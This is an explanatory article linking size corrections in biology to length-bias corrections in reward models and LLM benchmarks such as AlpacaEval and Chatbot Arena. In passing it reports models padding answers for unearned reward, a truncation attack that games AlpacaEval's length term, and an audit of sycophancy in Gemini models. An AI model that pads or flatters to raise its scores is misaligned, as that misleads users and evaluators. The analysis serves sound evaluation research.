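Sparrow A is lighter but in better condition for its size. Its lead is 3.2 grams with one fitted line and 1.5 grams with the other.

For 2.95 to be the true slope, the reliability of tarsus length would have to be 0.78, meaning that 22 percent of its variance on the log scale is noise. Caliper measurements are probably less noisy than that. But ecologists use the tarsus as a stand-in for the size of the whole skeleton, and birds of equal overall size can have legs of different length. Whether the steeper line is right depends on whether they want to remove the effect of tarsus length itself or of overall skeletal size.

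If mass were proportional to the cube of length, b would be 3, but published slopes range widely around that value. *Sympatry leads to reduced body condition in chickadees that occasionally hybridize* gives 1.09 and 1.12 for two species, using the tarsus. *Does habitat disturbance affect stress, body condition and parasitism*, a study of two lemur species, gives 4.98 and 5.00, using head width. The lemur slopes may be high because lemurs of the same head width differ a lot in stored fat. An SMA slope would then treat some of the variation in fat as an effect of size, although the index should detect fat.

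The exponent can be estimated from the data or fixed in advance. *The effects of two short-chain perfluoroalkyl carboxylic acids (PFCAs)*, an experiment on leopard frog tadpoles, estimated it from untreated animals only, so that the chemicals couldn't influence it. *A Unified Approach to Analysis of Body Condition in Green Toads* recommends a fixed exponent of 3 for comparing populations, and predicts that the index and ordinary residuals will agree closely within one data set. Only tests against measured body fat can show which is better.

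### Rewards are already on a log scale

A developer can't take the log of a reward, which may be negative and has no true zero. But rewards already behave like logarithms. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that response A beats response B are e^R(A) / e^R(B), a ratio of two positive strengths. If strength follows a power law in length, the reward is a straight line in log length:

strength = a × length^b

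reward = log(a) + b × log(length)

Subtracting b × log(length) from the reward is the same as dividing the strength by length^b. Dividing the strength avoids the problem of the arbitrary constant, because adding a constant to every reward only multiplies every strength by the same factor, like a change of units.

The biologists' dispute about the trait's errors therefore mostly disappears, leaving the question of whether to take the log of length. A penalty on log length reduces the reward by the same amount when a response grows from 100 to 200 tokens as when it grows from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas a fixed penalty per token reduces it ten times as much in the second case.

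Raw token counts can also give one response the influence that the elephant had. Suppose nine responses have 100, 200 and so on up to 900 tokens, and a tenth has 8,000. The tenth accounts for 89 percent of the variation in length, so it largely determines the slope of a fitted straight line. On a log scale it still accounts for 59 percent. Huang and colleagues' local regression limits this influence, because a distant response can't affect the curve at ordinary lengths.

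Converting an average score difference back to a win probability also introduces error here. If one model ties another on one prompt and leads by 4 points on the next, its average lead is 2 points, which corresponds to an 88 percent chance of winning. But its chances on the two prompts are 50 and 98 percent, which average 74 percent.

### Exact length, uncertain padding

Token counts have no measurement error, so ordinary least squares is the right method if the aim is to remove the effect of length itself. The standardized major axis line that biologists use is steeper and would overcorrect for length. With a correlation of 0.3 between reward and length, its slope would be more than three times the least-squares slope.

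Most developers don't object to length itself, though. They object to padding, and length measures padding badly because it also includes useful content. Suppose the two vary independently between responses, and padding accounts for 40 percent of the variance in length. The fitted slope is then a weighted average:

fitted slope = 0.4 × effect of a padding token + 0.6 × effect of a content token

Suppose 100 tokens of padding raise the score by 1 point and content tokens have no effect. With a reliability of 0.4, the slope is 0.4 points per 100 tokens. The correction therefore leaves 0.6 unearned points for every 100 tokens of padding, and takes 0.4 points from a response with 100 extra tokens of content. This is the same under-correction that biologists face.

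But useful content normally raises the score. If it adds 2 points per 100 tokens, the slope is 1.6, and each 100 tokens of padding now lowers a response's corrected score by 0.6 points instead of raising it by that amount. Random error in size always flattens the line in biology, but the slope fitted to correct for padding can be too shallow or too steep, because the "noise" in length is partly the quality that the reward should measure.

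Researchers often claim that one variable predicts an outcome even after controlling for another. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that when the control is unreliable, significance tests can wrongly support such claims far more often than the nominal 5 percent. The error rate was highest with large samples and moderate reliability, where it was sometimes close to 100 percent.

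The same would happen to an evaluator comparing two language models that differ only in padding, by 100 tokens on average. In the example where content has no effect, controlling for length leaves a gap of 0.6 points. Adding prompts narrows the margin of error without shrinking the gap, so with enough prompts the evaluator will almost certainly report a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* concludes from new derivations and simulations that the reversal suggested by the finding about moderate reliability is an artefact. That finding had raised the worry that a somewhat better measure of the confounder might make matters worse.

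Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which combine several imperfect measures of the same thing. Measures of padding might be length, repetition and human ratings of wordiness. With only one measure, a researcher can still calculate how reliable it would have to be for a conclusion to hold, as PLOS explains in a blog post on the paper. Suppose model A outscores model B by 1.2 points and writes 100 more tokens, all of them padding, and the fitted slope is 0.4 points per 100 tokens. Ordinary adjustment leaves a lead of 0.8 points. With a reliability of 0.5, the true slope is 0.8 and the lead shrinks to 0.4. The lead disappears at a reliability of one third, so the claim that A is better requires a higher reliability than that.

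Developers can change padding and content separately, an option biologists usually lack. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, train a reward model on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. They report less length bias and more concise answers from the trained policy. The approach depends on the content-matched pairs actually having similar content, but it doesn't need length as a proxy for padding.

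### Which curve fits length bias?

A curve of the wrong shape can correct too little at some lengths and too much at others. Suppose the true bias rises by 1 point per 100 tokens up to 200 tokens and then stays flat. A straight-line penalty of 0.5 points per 100 tokens would leave a 200-token response half a point too high relative to a 100-token one, and a 600-token response one point too low relative to a 400-token one.

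| Shape | Example | What the shape assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Fixed penalty per character | Every extra character earns the same undeserved credit |
| Line in log length | Power law for strength | Every doubling of length earns the same credit |
| Saturating function | Length term in AlpacaEval | Credit levels off when the difference in length is large |
| Local regression | Huang and colleagues' calibration | The curve is smooth, with enough responses at every length |
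| Learned curve | FiMi-RM | A small neural network can learn the curve from length alone |

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called FiMi-RM. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, has three training stages (a 2026 conference version changed the loss function, models and results). The first stage trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and leaves its length bias in place. The second trains a small network to predict the reward from the length of the response alone, with a loss function that favours predictions close to the reward and strongly correlated with it.

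In the last stage, they resume training the reward model on human preferences, with an added penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. They switch between training the reward model and training the small network every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes. They use the curve to change the reward model itself, whereas Huang and colleagues subtract theirs from the finished scores.

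In Qwen2.5 models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the fitted curve showed reward rising almost linearly with length below 100 tokens and more slowly between 100 and 200. Beyond 200 tokens, Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the relation from noise. The bias may level off there, or the data may simply contain few long responses. Either way, the curve is a poor guide to current chat models, whose answers often run to 1,000 tokens or more.

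The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Win rates are length-controlled, and GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the model before preference training. Best-of-8 is best-of-N selection with N = 8.

| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, preferred response shorter | Best-of-8: win rate and tokens | DPO: win rate and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.1% | 58.7% | 70.3%, 170 | 68.1%, 180 |
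| Odin | 78.7% | 60.0% | 71.6%, 123 | 68.2%, 175 |
| FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 72.8%, 146 | 70.2%, 140 |

FiMi-RM came much closer to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pairs. Its overall accuracy fell from 70.8 to 69.0 percent, because the longer response is preferred in 58 percent of pairs, so a bias towards length helps. The win rates rose by two to three points. For a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was 2.0 points with best-of-8 and only 0.2 with DPO.

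The curved shape may not be responsible for these gains, because Odin, the only other correction in the comparison, has a different architecture as well as targeting a linear relation. A fairer test would run the same three stages with a straight line in place of the network. The learned curve, like Huang and colleagues' curve, includes any part of the relation that quality justifies. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length, since people often favour more detailed answers.

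## Can a covariance model compare groups that differ in size?

A covariance model (ANCOVA) has a term for each group, so a real difference between groups can't bias its slope on size. With a residual index, it can. Researchers who measure energy use in mice now recommend ANCOVA as their standard method, after decades of dividing energy use by body weight.

### Adjusted means

For an animal of size x in group k, the model is:

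y = g_k + β × (x − average size) + error

*Adult Onset Global Loss of the Fto Gene Alters Body Composition*, a study of mice that lack a gene linked to obesity, uses this model to compare energy expenditure between genotypes, with lean mass as x. The average size covers all the animals in the study, so g_k is the value the model predicts for a member of group k that has this size. Statisticians call it the adjusted mean:

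adjusted mean = group mean − β × (group's average size − overall average size)

Suppose a group of lean mice averages 25 grams and uses 0.40 kcal per hour, and an equal number of obese mice averages 35 grams and uses 0.48. Within each group, each extra gram goes with another 0.006 kcal per hour. At the overall average weight of 30 grams, the adjusted means are 0.43 for the lean mice and 0.45 for the obese mice. The obese mice use 20 percent more energy in total, 14 percent less per gram and about 5 percent more at equal weight.

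*Measuring Energy Metabolism in the Mouse* usefully describes the adjustment as sliding every data point along parallel sloping lines until all the mice are at the average weight, then comparing the two clusters. The article also describes ANCOVA as fitting a gradient to the data and comparing the groups' residuals. This is misleading if the gradient comes from a regression without a group term, because that procedure would be the residual index.

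### Obese and lean mice

Dividing energy use by body weight works poorly for mice because extra weight is often fat, which uses less energy than other tissue. *Measuring Energy Metabolism in the Mouse* illustrates this with two invented mice. One weighs 40 grams, including 10 of fat, and the other weighs 50 grams, including 20 of fat. In both, lean tissue uses 30 milliwatts per gram and fat uses 10.

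| Measure | 40 g mouse | 50 g mouse | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (mW) | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Per gram of body weight | 25 | 22 | −12% |
| Per gram^0.75 | 62.9 | 58.5 | −7% |
| Per gram of lean tissue | 33.3 | 36.7 | +10% |

Every gram of each tissue works at the same rate in both mice, yet none of the ratios is equal.

ANCOVA on body weight can still give the wrong answer, because its slope depends on why weight varies within each strain. If mice of the same strain differ only in fat, the slope is 10 milliwatts per gram and the adjusted difference is 100 − 10 × 10 = 0, which is correct. But if heavier mice have more of both tissues, in the usual proportions for their strain, the slope is about 23.5 and the adjusted difference is −135 milliwatts, so the fatter strain wrongly appears to have a slow metabolism. Entering lean mass and fat mass as two covariates gives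 the right answer if the two vary separately enough for the regression to distinguish their effects.

*A guide to analysis of mouse energy metabolism* (Tschöp, Speakman and colleagues, 2011) compared these methods on real mice. For three months, 20 mice ate freely and 58 ate 60 percent as much.

| Analysis of resting metabolic rate | Result for the restricted mice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Total rate | Lower | 0.01 |
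| Rate per gram of body weight | Higher | < 0.001 |
| Rate per gram of fat-free mass | No significant difference | 0.275 |
| ANCOVA with body mass | No significant difference | 0.16 |
| ANCOVA with fat-free mass and fat mass | No significant difference | 0.65 |

The last analysis gave a slope of 0.62 for fat-free mass and 0.20 for fat, so fat contributed about a third as much per gram. Dividing by fat-free mass ignores fat's contribution. This method agreed with ANCOVA here, but it creates a difference of 10 percent in the two-mouse example.

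Tschöp and colleagues conclude that restriction had no effect beyond its effect on body mass. The p-values alone can't establish this, because the study could have missed a small effect. According to *Measuring Energy Metabolism in the Mouse*, a typical study of energy intake may need 200 mice per genotype to detect a difference of 3 to 5 percent. Some researchers have defended division by arguing that ANCOVA needs larger samples, but a sample too small for ANCOVA is also too small for a reliable comparison by division.

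The same review found that, of more than 50 papers on mouse metabolism, almost 70 percent had divided by body weight, and that fewer than 2 percent of studies of genotype had used ANCOVA. *A consensus guide to preclinical indirect calorimetry experiments* (Banks, Allison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem persists. (Indirect calorimetry estimates energy use from the oxygen an animal consumes and the carbon dioxide it produces.) The guide tabulates 20 analyses of one signalling pathway, 15 of which divided oxygen use by total or lean body mass.

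One of those analyses concerned unusually muscular mice that lack the protein myostatin. These mice used more oxygen than ordinary mice in total but less per kilogram, and the published abstract gave the per-kilogram result. The guide also compares genetically identical mice on high-fat and low-fat diets. Those on the high-fat diet used more oxygen per hour but less per kilogram. In an ANCOVA with body mass as the covariate, they used significantly more at equal mass.

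Banks and colleagues want researchers to report oxygen use in millilitres per hour and energy expenditure in kilocalories per hour, and to account for body weight only in the statistical analysis. They ask anyone who keeps dividing by weight to justify it.

Choosing the covariate still takes judgment. The guide's default is total mass, but lean mass is also acceptable and led to the same conclusion in the guide's example. Separate measures of muscle, liver and other organs describe the body better, but each added component lowers the power to detect a difference between groups (*Detection of thermogenesis in rodents in response to anti-obesity drugs*).

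### Lines that cross

The adjusted difference is a single number, so it is valid at every mass only if the groups' lines are parallel. Suppose energy use is 0.20 + 0.008 × mass in one group and 0.32 + 0.004 × mass in the other. Which group uses more energy then depends on mass. At 25 grams the second group uses more (0.42 against 0.40 kcal per hour), at 30 grams they are equal, and at 35 grams the first uses more (0.48 against 0.46).

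Banks and colleagues therefore recommend testing for an interaction between group and mass before running ANCOVA, and fitting separate slopes if the interaction is significant. *A UBE3A‐UTX Proteostasis‐Epigenetic Axis Governs Hypothalamic Energy Homeostasis*, a study of genetically altered mice, follows this order, with lean mass as the covariate. In a small study, though, a non-significant interaction is weak evidence that the slopes are similar, because the test can miss even a large difference.

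### Groups that do not overlap

A more serious problem arises when every mouse in one group is heavier than every mouse in the other, because each group's line then has to extend into a range where that group has no animals. *Measuring Energy Metabolism in the Mouse* warns that ANCOVA may then miss a genotype effect simply because the data don't overlap. The paper suggests fitting a separate line to each group and comparing predictions at a mass midway between the groups, but the confidence intervals may be too wide to be useful.

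The standard error of the adjusted difference shows how fast precision disappears:

standard error = σ × √(1/n1 + 1/n2 + D²/S)

Here σ is the scatter around the lines, n1 and n2 are the group sizes, D is the difference between the groups' average masses, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each mouse's mass and its group's average. With 16 mice per group and a standard deviation in mass of 2 grams within each group, the standard error is 0.35σ if the groups have the same average mass. If the averages differ by 8 grams, it rises to 0.81σ, about the same as in a study with three mice per group and equal average masses.

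More mice would narrow the interval but would not show whether the lines stay straight and parallel across the gap, because neither group has any mice there. ANCOVA software prints an adjusted mean even without data in the gap.

### When the treatment changes the covariate

A high-fat diet makes mice heavier, and restricting food makes them lighter. To compare groups at equal weight, the analyst in effect matches an unusually light mouse on the high-fat diet with an unusually heavy one on the low-fat diet. Those mice may also differ from the rest of their groups in appetite, activity or health.

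The experimenter may also have had a broader question in mind than the one ANCOVA is used to answer. The food-restricted mice did use less energy in total. The ANCOVA result suggests that their lower body mass can account for this, but not that restriction left their energy use unchanged.

Gregory Miller and Jean Chapman warned psychologists in 2001 that ANCOVA can't "control for" a covariate on which groups differ for reasons other than chance, because removing the covariate's effect may remove part of what makes the groups different. Random assignment doesn't help if researchers measure the covariate after treatment has begun. Measuring early can help, and both mouse guides advise measuring energy use before the groups' body weights have diverged.

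Lord's paradox shows how much a group comparison can depend on the adjustment. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord imagined a university that wants to know whether its dining-hall food affects men and women differently. Suppose the men average 75 kilograms in both September and June, and the women average 60. Individual students gain or lose weight, and within each sex the slope of June weight on September weight is 0.6.

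One statistician compares average gains. Both are zero, so the food has had no different effect on the two sexes. Another uses ANCOVA with September weight as the covariate:

adjusted difference = (75 − 60) − 0.6 × (75 − 60) = 6 kilograms

Among students who weighed 67.5 kilograms in September, the men average 70.5 in June and the women average 64.5. These men were light for their sex and tend to gain weight, back towards the male average of 75, while the women were heavy for theirs and tend to lose weight, back towards the female average of 60.

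Both statisticians have calculated correctly. Comparing gains fixes the slope on September weight at 1, while ANCOVA estimates it from the data. If students' weights only fluctuate around stable personal averages, September weight is a noisy measure of those averages, with a reliability of 0.6. Dividing the estimated slope of 0.6 by this reliability gives a true slope of 1, and the adjusted difference disappears. If September weight influences June weight with a slope of 0.6, the adjusted difference of six kilograms is real. We can't tell which is true from the weights alone. We also can't determine the food's effect from them, because every student ate the same food.

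### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known covariance model for language models adjusts for answer length as ANCOVA adjusts for body mass. It is used with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answer and gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

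Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to these probabilities:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The terms are:

- model term = θ_m − θ_b, the difference in general strength between the evaluated model m and the baseline b;
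- length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences);
- instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline and the ψ values set how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison.

The tanh function makes the length term level off. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so Dubois and colleagues assume that extra length soon has little further effect on the judge's preference. The instruction term acts as an ordinary extra covariate, accounting for variation that would otherwise make the other estimates less precise.

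The fit has two stages. First, a joint regression on all leaderboard models estimates the difficulty of each instruction. Then a separate regression for each model estimates its strength, length coefficient φ and response to difficulty, so adding a model doesn't change the existing scores.

Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and averaging the resulting predictions over the instructions. For example, suppose a model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its model term is −0.4, and there is no instruction effect. With φ = 1, the length term is 0.76, so the model's predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59 percent. At equal length it is logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent.

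Averaging probabilities rather than scores avoids the error that arises when an analyst converts an average reward gap into a win rate. The result also still behaves like a win rate, in that the baseline scores exactly 50 percent against itself and swapping the two models turns 30 percent into 70 percent. Dubois and colleagues point out that dividing a win rate by length generally destroys these properties.

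The correction can change a ranking considerably. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, and a Mistral-based model from Snorkel averaged 2,616. Their raw win rates were 15.8 and 34.9 percent, but their length-controlled win rates were 30.2 and 30.0 percent. Over the whole leaderboard, the correction also brought the ranking closer to human votes. The toolkit documented in EvalScope's *alpaca eval* runs the benchmark but doesn't support length-controlled win rates.

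Unlike ordinary ANCOVA, the method gives each model its own slope on length, so it doesn't assume parallel lines, but each slope then depends on one model's 805 comparisons. It also shares ANCOVA's difficulty with a covariate that the treatment changes, because models' answers differ in length partly because they include different things. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the length-dependent part of a win rate to the amount of information in a response, and setting the length term to zero also removes any credit for that information.

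### Deliberate truncation

A developer could exploit the length term by cutting bad answers short. Suppose a model answers 10 percent of instructions well, at the baseline's length, and wins 60 percent of those comparisons. The developer truncates every other answer to a few characters, and these win 1 percent of the time. The raw win rate is 6.9 percent. But every bad answer is very short, so the regression can attribute the losses to length and predict a win rate of about 60 percent at equal length.

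Dubois and colleagues tried a similar attack by truncating GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7 percent, which the correction without a safeguard raised to 25.9 percent. They therefore added weak regularisation to φ, which penalises large values of the coefficient. The fit then attributes poor performance to the model term first, and only the remainder to length. With the penalty, the attack produced a win rate of 12.2 percent, less than half as much but still more than three times the raw rate. The penalty made no noticeable difference for models that nobody had manipulated.

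### A model that is always longer

The same difficulty can arise without any manipulation. Suppose a model's answers average about 200 tokens longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 60 tokens in the differences. The length feature is then tanh(200/60), or 0.997, at the average difference, and still 0.98 for an answer only 140 tokens longer. Because the feature is nearly constant across most instructions, the length term behaves like a second model term.

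If the raw win rate is 60 percent, the two terms must add up to about 0.41, leaving instruction difficulty aside. The data hardly restrict how they divide that total:

| Length coefficient φ | Model term | Predicted raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 60% | 50% |
| 1.0 | −0.59 | 60% | 36% |

The few instructions where the two answers are close in length still provide some information. If the length differences are normally distributed and the verdicts are simple wins and losses, 805 comparisons give φ a standard error of roughly 1.3. It would be about 0.11 for a model whose length differences average zero.

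Because the data contain so little evidence about the split, the penalty on φ largely determines it. The penalty pushes φ toward small values, and therefore toward the first row of the table. The correction would then be weakest for the models whose length differs most reliably from the baseline's. A consistently longer model could keep most of its undeserved advantage, and a consistently shorter one could keep most of its disadvantage.

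The formula divides by the standard deviation of the differences in length between the two models' answers. A larger divisor, such as the standard deviation over a whole leaderboard, would move the feature away from the flat part of the tanh curve, but it wouldn't supply the missing comparisons at equal length.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, using the term from causal inference, positivity. To estimate how length affects a model's win rate, an evaluator needs both long and short answers from that model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check that it has both.

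They suspected the problem in one of their own results. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers, its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points. But its best checkpoint gained only 2.5 points on one version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Another model, trained on minimally revised answers, gained 7.7 points on that version but only 5.1 points in win rate.

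This evidence is suggestive at most. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not report whether the model's answers ever matched the baseline's in length. The first model had also learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, on which AlpacaEval's judge is built, and judges can favour answers that resemble their own. The paper's table also includes two models whose answers grew by more than 6,000 characters and whose length-controlled win rates fell, so much longer answers don't guarantee an inflated score.

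The length-balanced win rate, an older alternative, makes the lack of overlap easier to see. It averages a model's results separately over instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and instructions where it is shorter, then weights the two averages equally. If the model's answers are always longer, one group is empty and the evaluator can see there is nothing to compare. But if one group has only a few answers, the method becomes unstable and easy to exploit. In Dubois and colleagues' truncation test, the win rate rose by 40.8 points under this method and by 8.5 under the regression with its penalty.

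D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting each model for shorter and longer answers, which would create the missing overlap in length. Experimenters can vary the length of a language model's answers far more easily than the size of a mouse. Dubois and colleagues had already asked six models for concise and for detailed answers, but to test the correction rather than to fit it. The prompts may change more than length, since asking for detail can also produce better explanations. The length-controlled win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 21.6 percent with the concise prompt and 33.8 percent with the detailed one.

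### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers, and its regression handles overlap differently. In August 2024 its operators introduced style control, which adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking. These are the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each difference is relative:

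feature = (A − B) / (A + B)

A and B are the two answers' lengths, or their counts of headings, lists or bold phrases. For length, this expression equals tanh(½ × log(A/B)), so it levels off, like AlpacaEval's length term. But it depends on the ratio of the lengths, so 200 tokens against 100 counts the same as 2,000 against 1,000.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The operators made the style-controlled ranking the default in 2025.

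Style control estimates one length coefficient for all models, as ANCOVA estimates one slope for all groups. If a model always writes more than its opponents, its length correction can therefore rely on votes between other models, whose answers vary more in relative length. This makes the estimate far more stable than one based on that model's own answers, but it again assumes parallel slopes. If voters reward extra length more in one model's answers than in others', perhaps because its padding reads better, that model keeps part of the advantage after the correction.

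## Is size a nuisance or part of what is being measured?

ANCOVA and the length-controlled win rate both estimate a difference at equal size or length, which isn't always the difference a researcher wants. Research on the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, shows how much the possible answers can differ. Several studies have reported that it is larger in women relative to brain size. Ardekani notes in *Sexual Dimorphism in the Human Corpus Callosum After Controlling for Brain Size* that other researchers suspect that dividing by brain size creates this difference, because men tend to have larger brains.

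Suppose men's brains are 12 percent larger on average, and that in both sexes the area of the corpus callosum rises with brain volume to the power 2/3, as it would if large brains were enlarged copies of small ones. Men's corpus callosum area is then 8 percent larger on average, but it is the same as women's at equal brain volume, and the ratio of area to brain volume is 4 percent lower in men. All three results are correct. The first is the total difference, the second is the difference not due to brain size, and the third is the difference in relative size, treated as a trait in itself.

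Smith (2005) distinguished the last two in *Relative Size versus Controlling for Size*, which covers research on this part of the brain. Ardekani's study compared 37 men and 37 women closely matched for brain size, which isolates the sex difference at equal size without fitting a slope.

### Causal paths through size

A richer diet might lead a species to evolve a larger brain by two paths. One runs straight from diet to brain size. The other runs from diet to body size and from there to brain size, because larger animals have larger brains. Let a be the effect of diet on body size, b the effect of body size on brain size, and c the direct effect of diet on brain size, with both sizes on a log scale:

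total effect on brain size = c + a × b

effect not passing through body size = c

effect on the ratio of brain to body = c + a × (b − 1)

If diet has no effect on body size, a is 0 and all three effects are equal. If b is 1, the isometry condition, the effect on the ratio equals the direct effect. In the corpus callosum example, c is 0 and b is 2/3, so the total effect and the effect on the ratio have opposite signs.

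Body size is a mediator here, and a regression of brain size on diet and body size estimates c, provided that nothing unmeasured influences both sizes. But body size might instead influence diet, since a large body may allow a species to live on different food. Body size would then be a common cause of diet and brain size, the path through it would not be part of diet's effect, and c would be the total effect. The measurements can look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true, just as the students' weights couldn't resolve Lord's paradox.

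A new training method can likewise raise a language model's score through the content of its answers or through their length. A company deciding which model to release usually wants the total effect, because its users will read the answers at their actual length. A researcher who suspects that the method only made answers longer needs a comparison at equal length. A customer who pays by the token may care most about the ratio of score to length.

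Content also affects length. A necessary warning takes words, so a comparison at equal length sets an answer with the warning against one that used those words for something else. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores medical answers against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more opportunities to meet them. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for concise and then for detailed answers, the median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and the score rose too. A doctor might well prefer the answer that covers more criteria, so the benchmark gives scores with and without a length adjustment and treats the adjusted ones only as a sensitivity analysis.

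### Opposite signs for brain and body

Adjusting for size can change the direction of a result as well as its magnitude. Rogell, Dowling and Husby (2019), in *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences*, examined how often this happens in research on brain evolution by re-analysing 129 estimates from 34 studies that related brain size to ecological factors. The median correlation between brain and body size was 0.938.

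Considered separately, brain size and body size were related to the ecological factor in the same direction in 87 percent of cases. When both were included in one model, their coefficients had opposite signs in 81 percent. The sign for body size changed about twice as often as the sign for brain size.

The formula for a standardised partial coefficient shows why. With brain size as the outcome, the coefficient on the ecological factor, adjusted for body size, is:

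coefficient = (r_brain,ecology − r_brain,body × r_body,ecology) / (1 − r_body,ecology²)

Each r is an ordinary correlation. If brain size correlates with body size at 0.938, and body size correlates with the ecological factor at 0.5, the product in the numerator is 0.469. Any brain–ecology correlation below 0.469 then gives a negative coefficient. For example, a correlation of 0.45 gives a coefficient of −0.03.

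If the ecological factor is the outcome instead, the denominator becomes 1 − r_brain,body², and the same data give −0.16. The sign stays the same because the numerator does not change. Rogell and colleagues simulated 19,500 data sets and found that the sign changed at very similar correlations in both kinds of model.

The coefficient for body size turns negative when the brain–ecology correlation exceeds 0.5/0.938, or 0.533, so both coefficients are positive only when that correlation is between 0.469 and 0.533. The coefficients therefore normally have opposite signs unless the ecological factor is almost equally correlated with brain and body. The 81 percent figure shows how sensitive these models are, but it doesn't show that 81 percent of the conclusions are wrong.

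A reversed sign can be correct for species of equal body size. It misleads when a biologist infers from it that evolution favoured smaller brains. Rogell and colleagues describe how this could happen. If a habitat favours larger bodies and brain size only partly catches up, the species there end up with larger brains than before but smaller ones relative to their bodies, without any selection for smaller brains.

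A reader needs to know how the habitat is related to body size to recognise such a case. Only five of the 34 studies clearly tested this relationship. Rogell and colleagues recommend reporting changes in body size and checking for reversed signs. They also point to breeding experiments, such as one that selected guppies for relative brain size with little or no change in body size.

### When relative brain size is the cause

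Biologists also use relative brain size to explain other traits, such as lifespan. *Using relative brain size as predictor variable* (Smeele, 2022) used simulations to test which regression recovers the true effects. When brain size was the outcome, a regression on body size and a third variable recovered both effects well. When relative brain size was a cause, a regression on absolute brain size and body size recovered the effect of brain size but not that of body size.

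In the main simulation, lifespan (or any other outcome) rises by one unit for each unit of body size and by one for each unit of relative brain size. Absolute brain size is the sum of body size and relative brain size. Therefore:

lifespan = body + relative brain = body + (brain − body) = brain

A regression on brain and body gives a coefficient of 1 for brain, which is right, and 0 for body, although the true effect of body size is 1. Across 20 data sets of 100 species each, the estimate for body size was wrong by 1.03 on average, and its interval never contained the true value. A structural equation model, which jointly estimates the line relating brain to body and the effect of deviations from that line, had an average error of 0.08.

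The zero means that a larger body with the same absolute brain size has no net effect, because the harm from a smaller relative brain cancels the benefit of the larger body. In general, the coefficient on body size equals its true effect minus b times the effect of relative brain size, where b is the slope of brain on body. The coefficient can be negative even when a larger body is beneficial, which may explain some of the reversals for body size that Rogell and colleagues found.

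The same algebra applies when a researcher predicts human ratings from a reward model's score and the length of each answer. If the reward model overvalues length, the coefficient on length is negative even when people are indifferent to length, because the regression subtracts the excess.

### Can a length correction reverse a sign?

Reward model scores usually correlate with length far less strongly than brain size does with body size. Lamparth and colleagues measured an average correlation strength of 0.316, and *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, found 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The table applies the formula to a correlation of 0.32 and to the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT. In every row, the third variable has a correlation of 0.5 with size or length. For rewards, this variable could be any feature of an answer, such as the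 amount of flattery. The last column gives the lowest and highest mathematically possible raw correlations.

| Trait and covariate | Their correlation | Raw correlation below which the adjusted sign is negative | Possible raw correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and body size | 0.938 | 0.469 | 0.17 to 0.77 |
| Reward and length, WebGPT | 0.72 | 0.36 | −0.24 to 0.96 |
| Reward and length, more typical | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.66 to 0.98 |

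Sign reversal is a much smaller danger with a typical reward model than in the brain example, where the raw correlation has to be positive, so every negative adjusted result is a reversal. With the reward model, only features with a raw correlation between 0 and 0.16 change sign. A raw correlation of 0.3 becomes an adjusted coefficient of about 0.19 with the reward model and −0.23 in the brain example.

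A length correction can still misrepresent how a reward model treats weakly rewarded features that need many words. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, found rank correlations between sycophancy scores and length of 0.55 in one category of prompts and 0.51 in another. With a correlation of 0.55, a length correction could make a reward model that slightly favours sycophantic answers appear to penalise them. The audit could not establish whether its judges scored longer answers higher because of their length or because they contained more flattery. In a third category the correlation was −0.16, because the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive.

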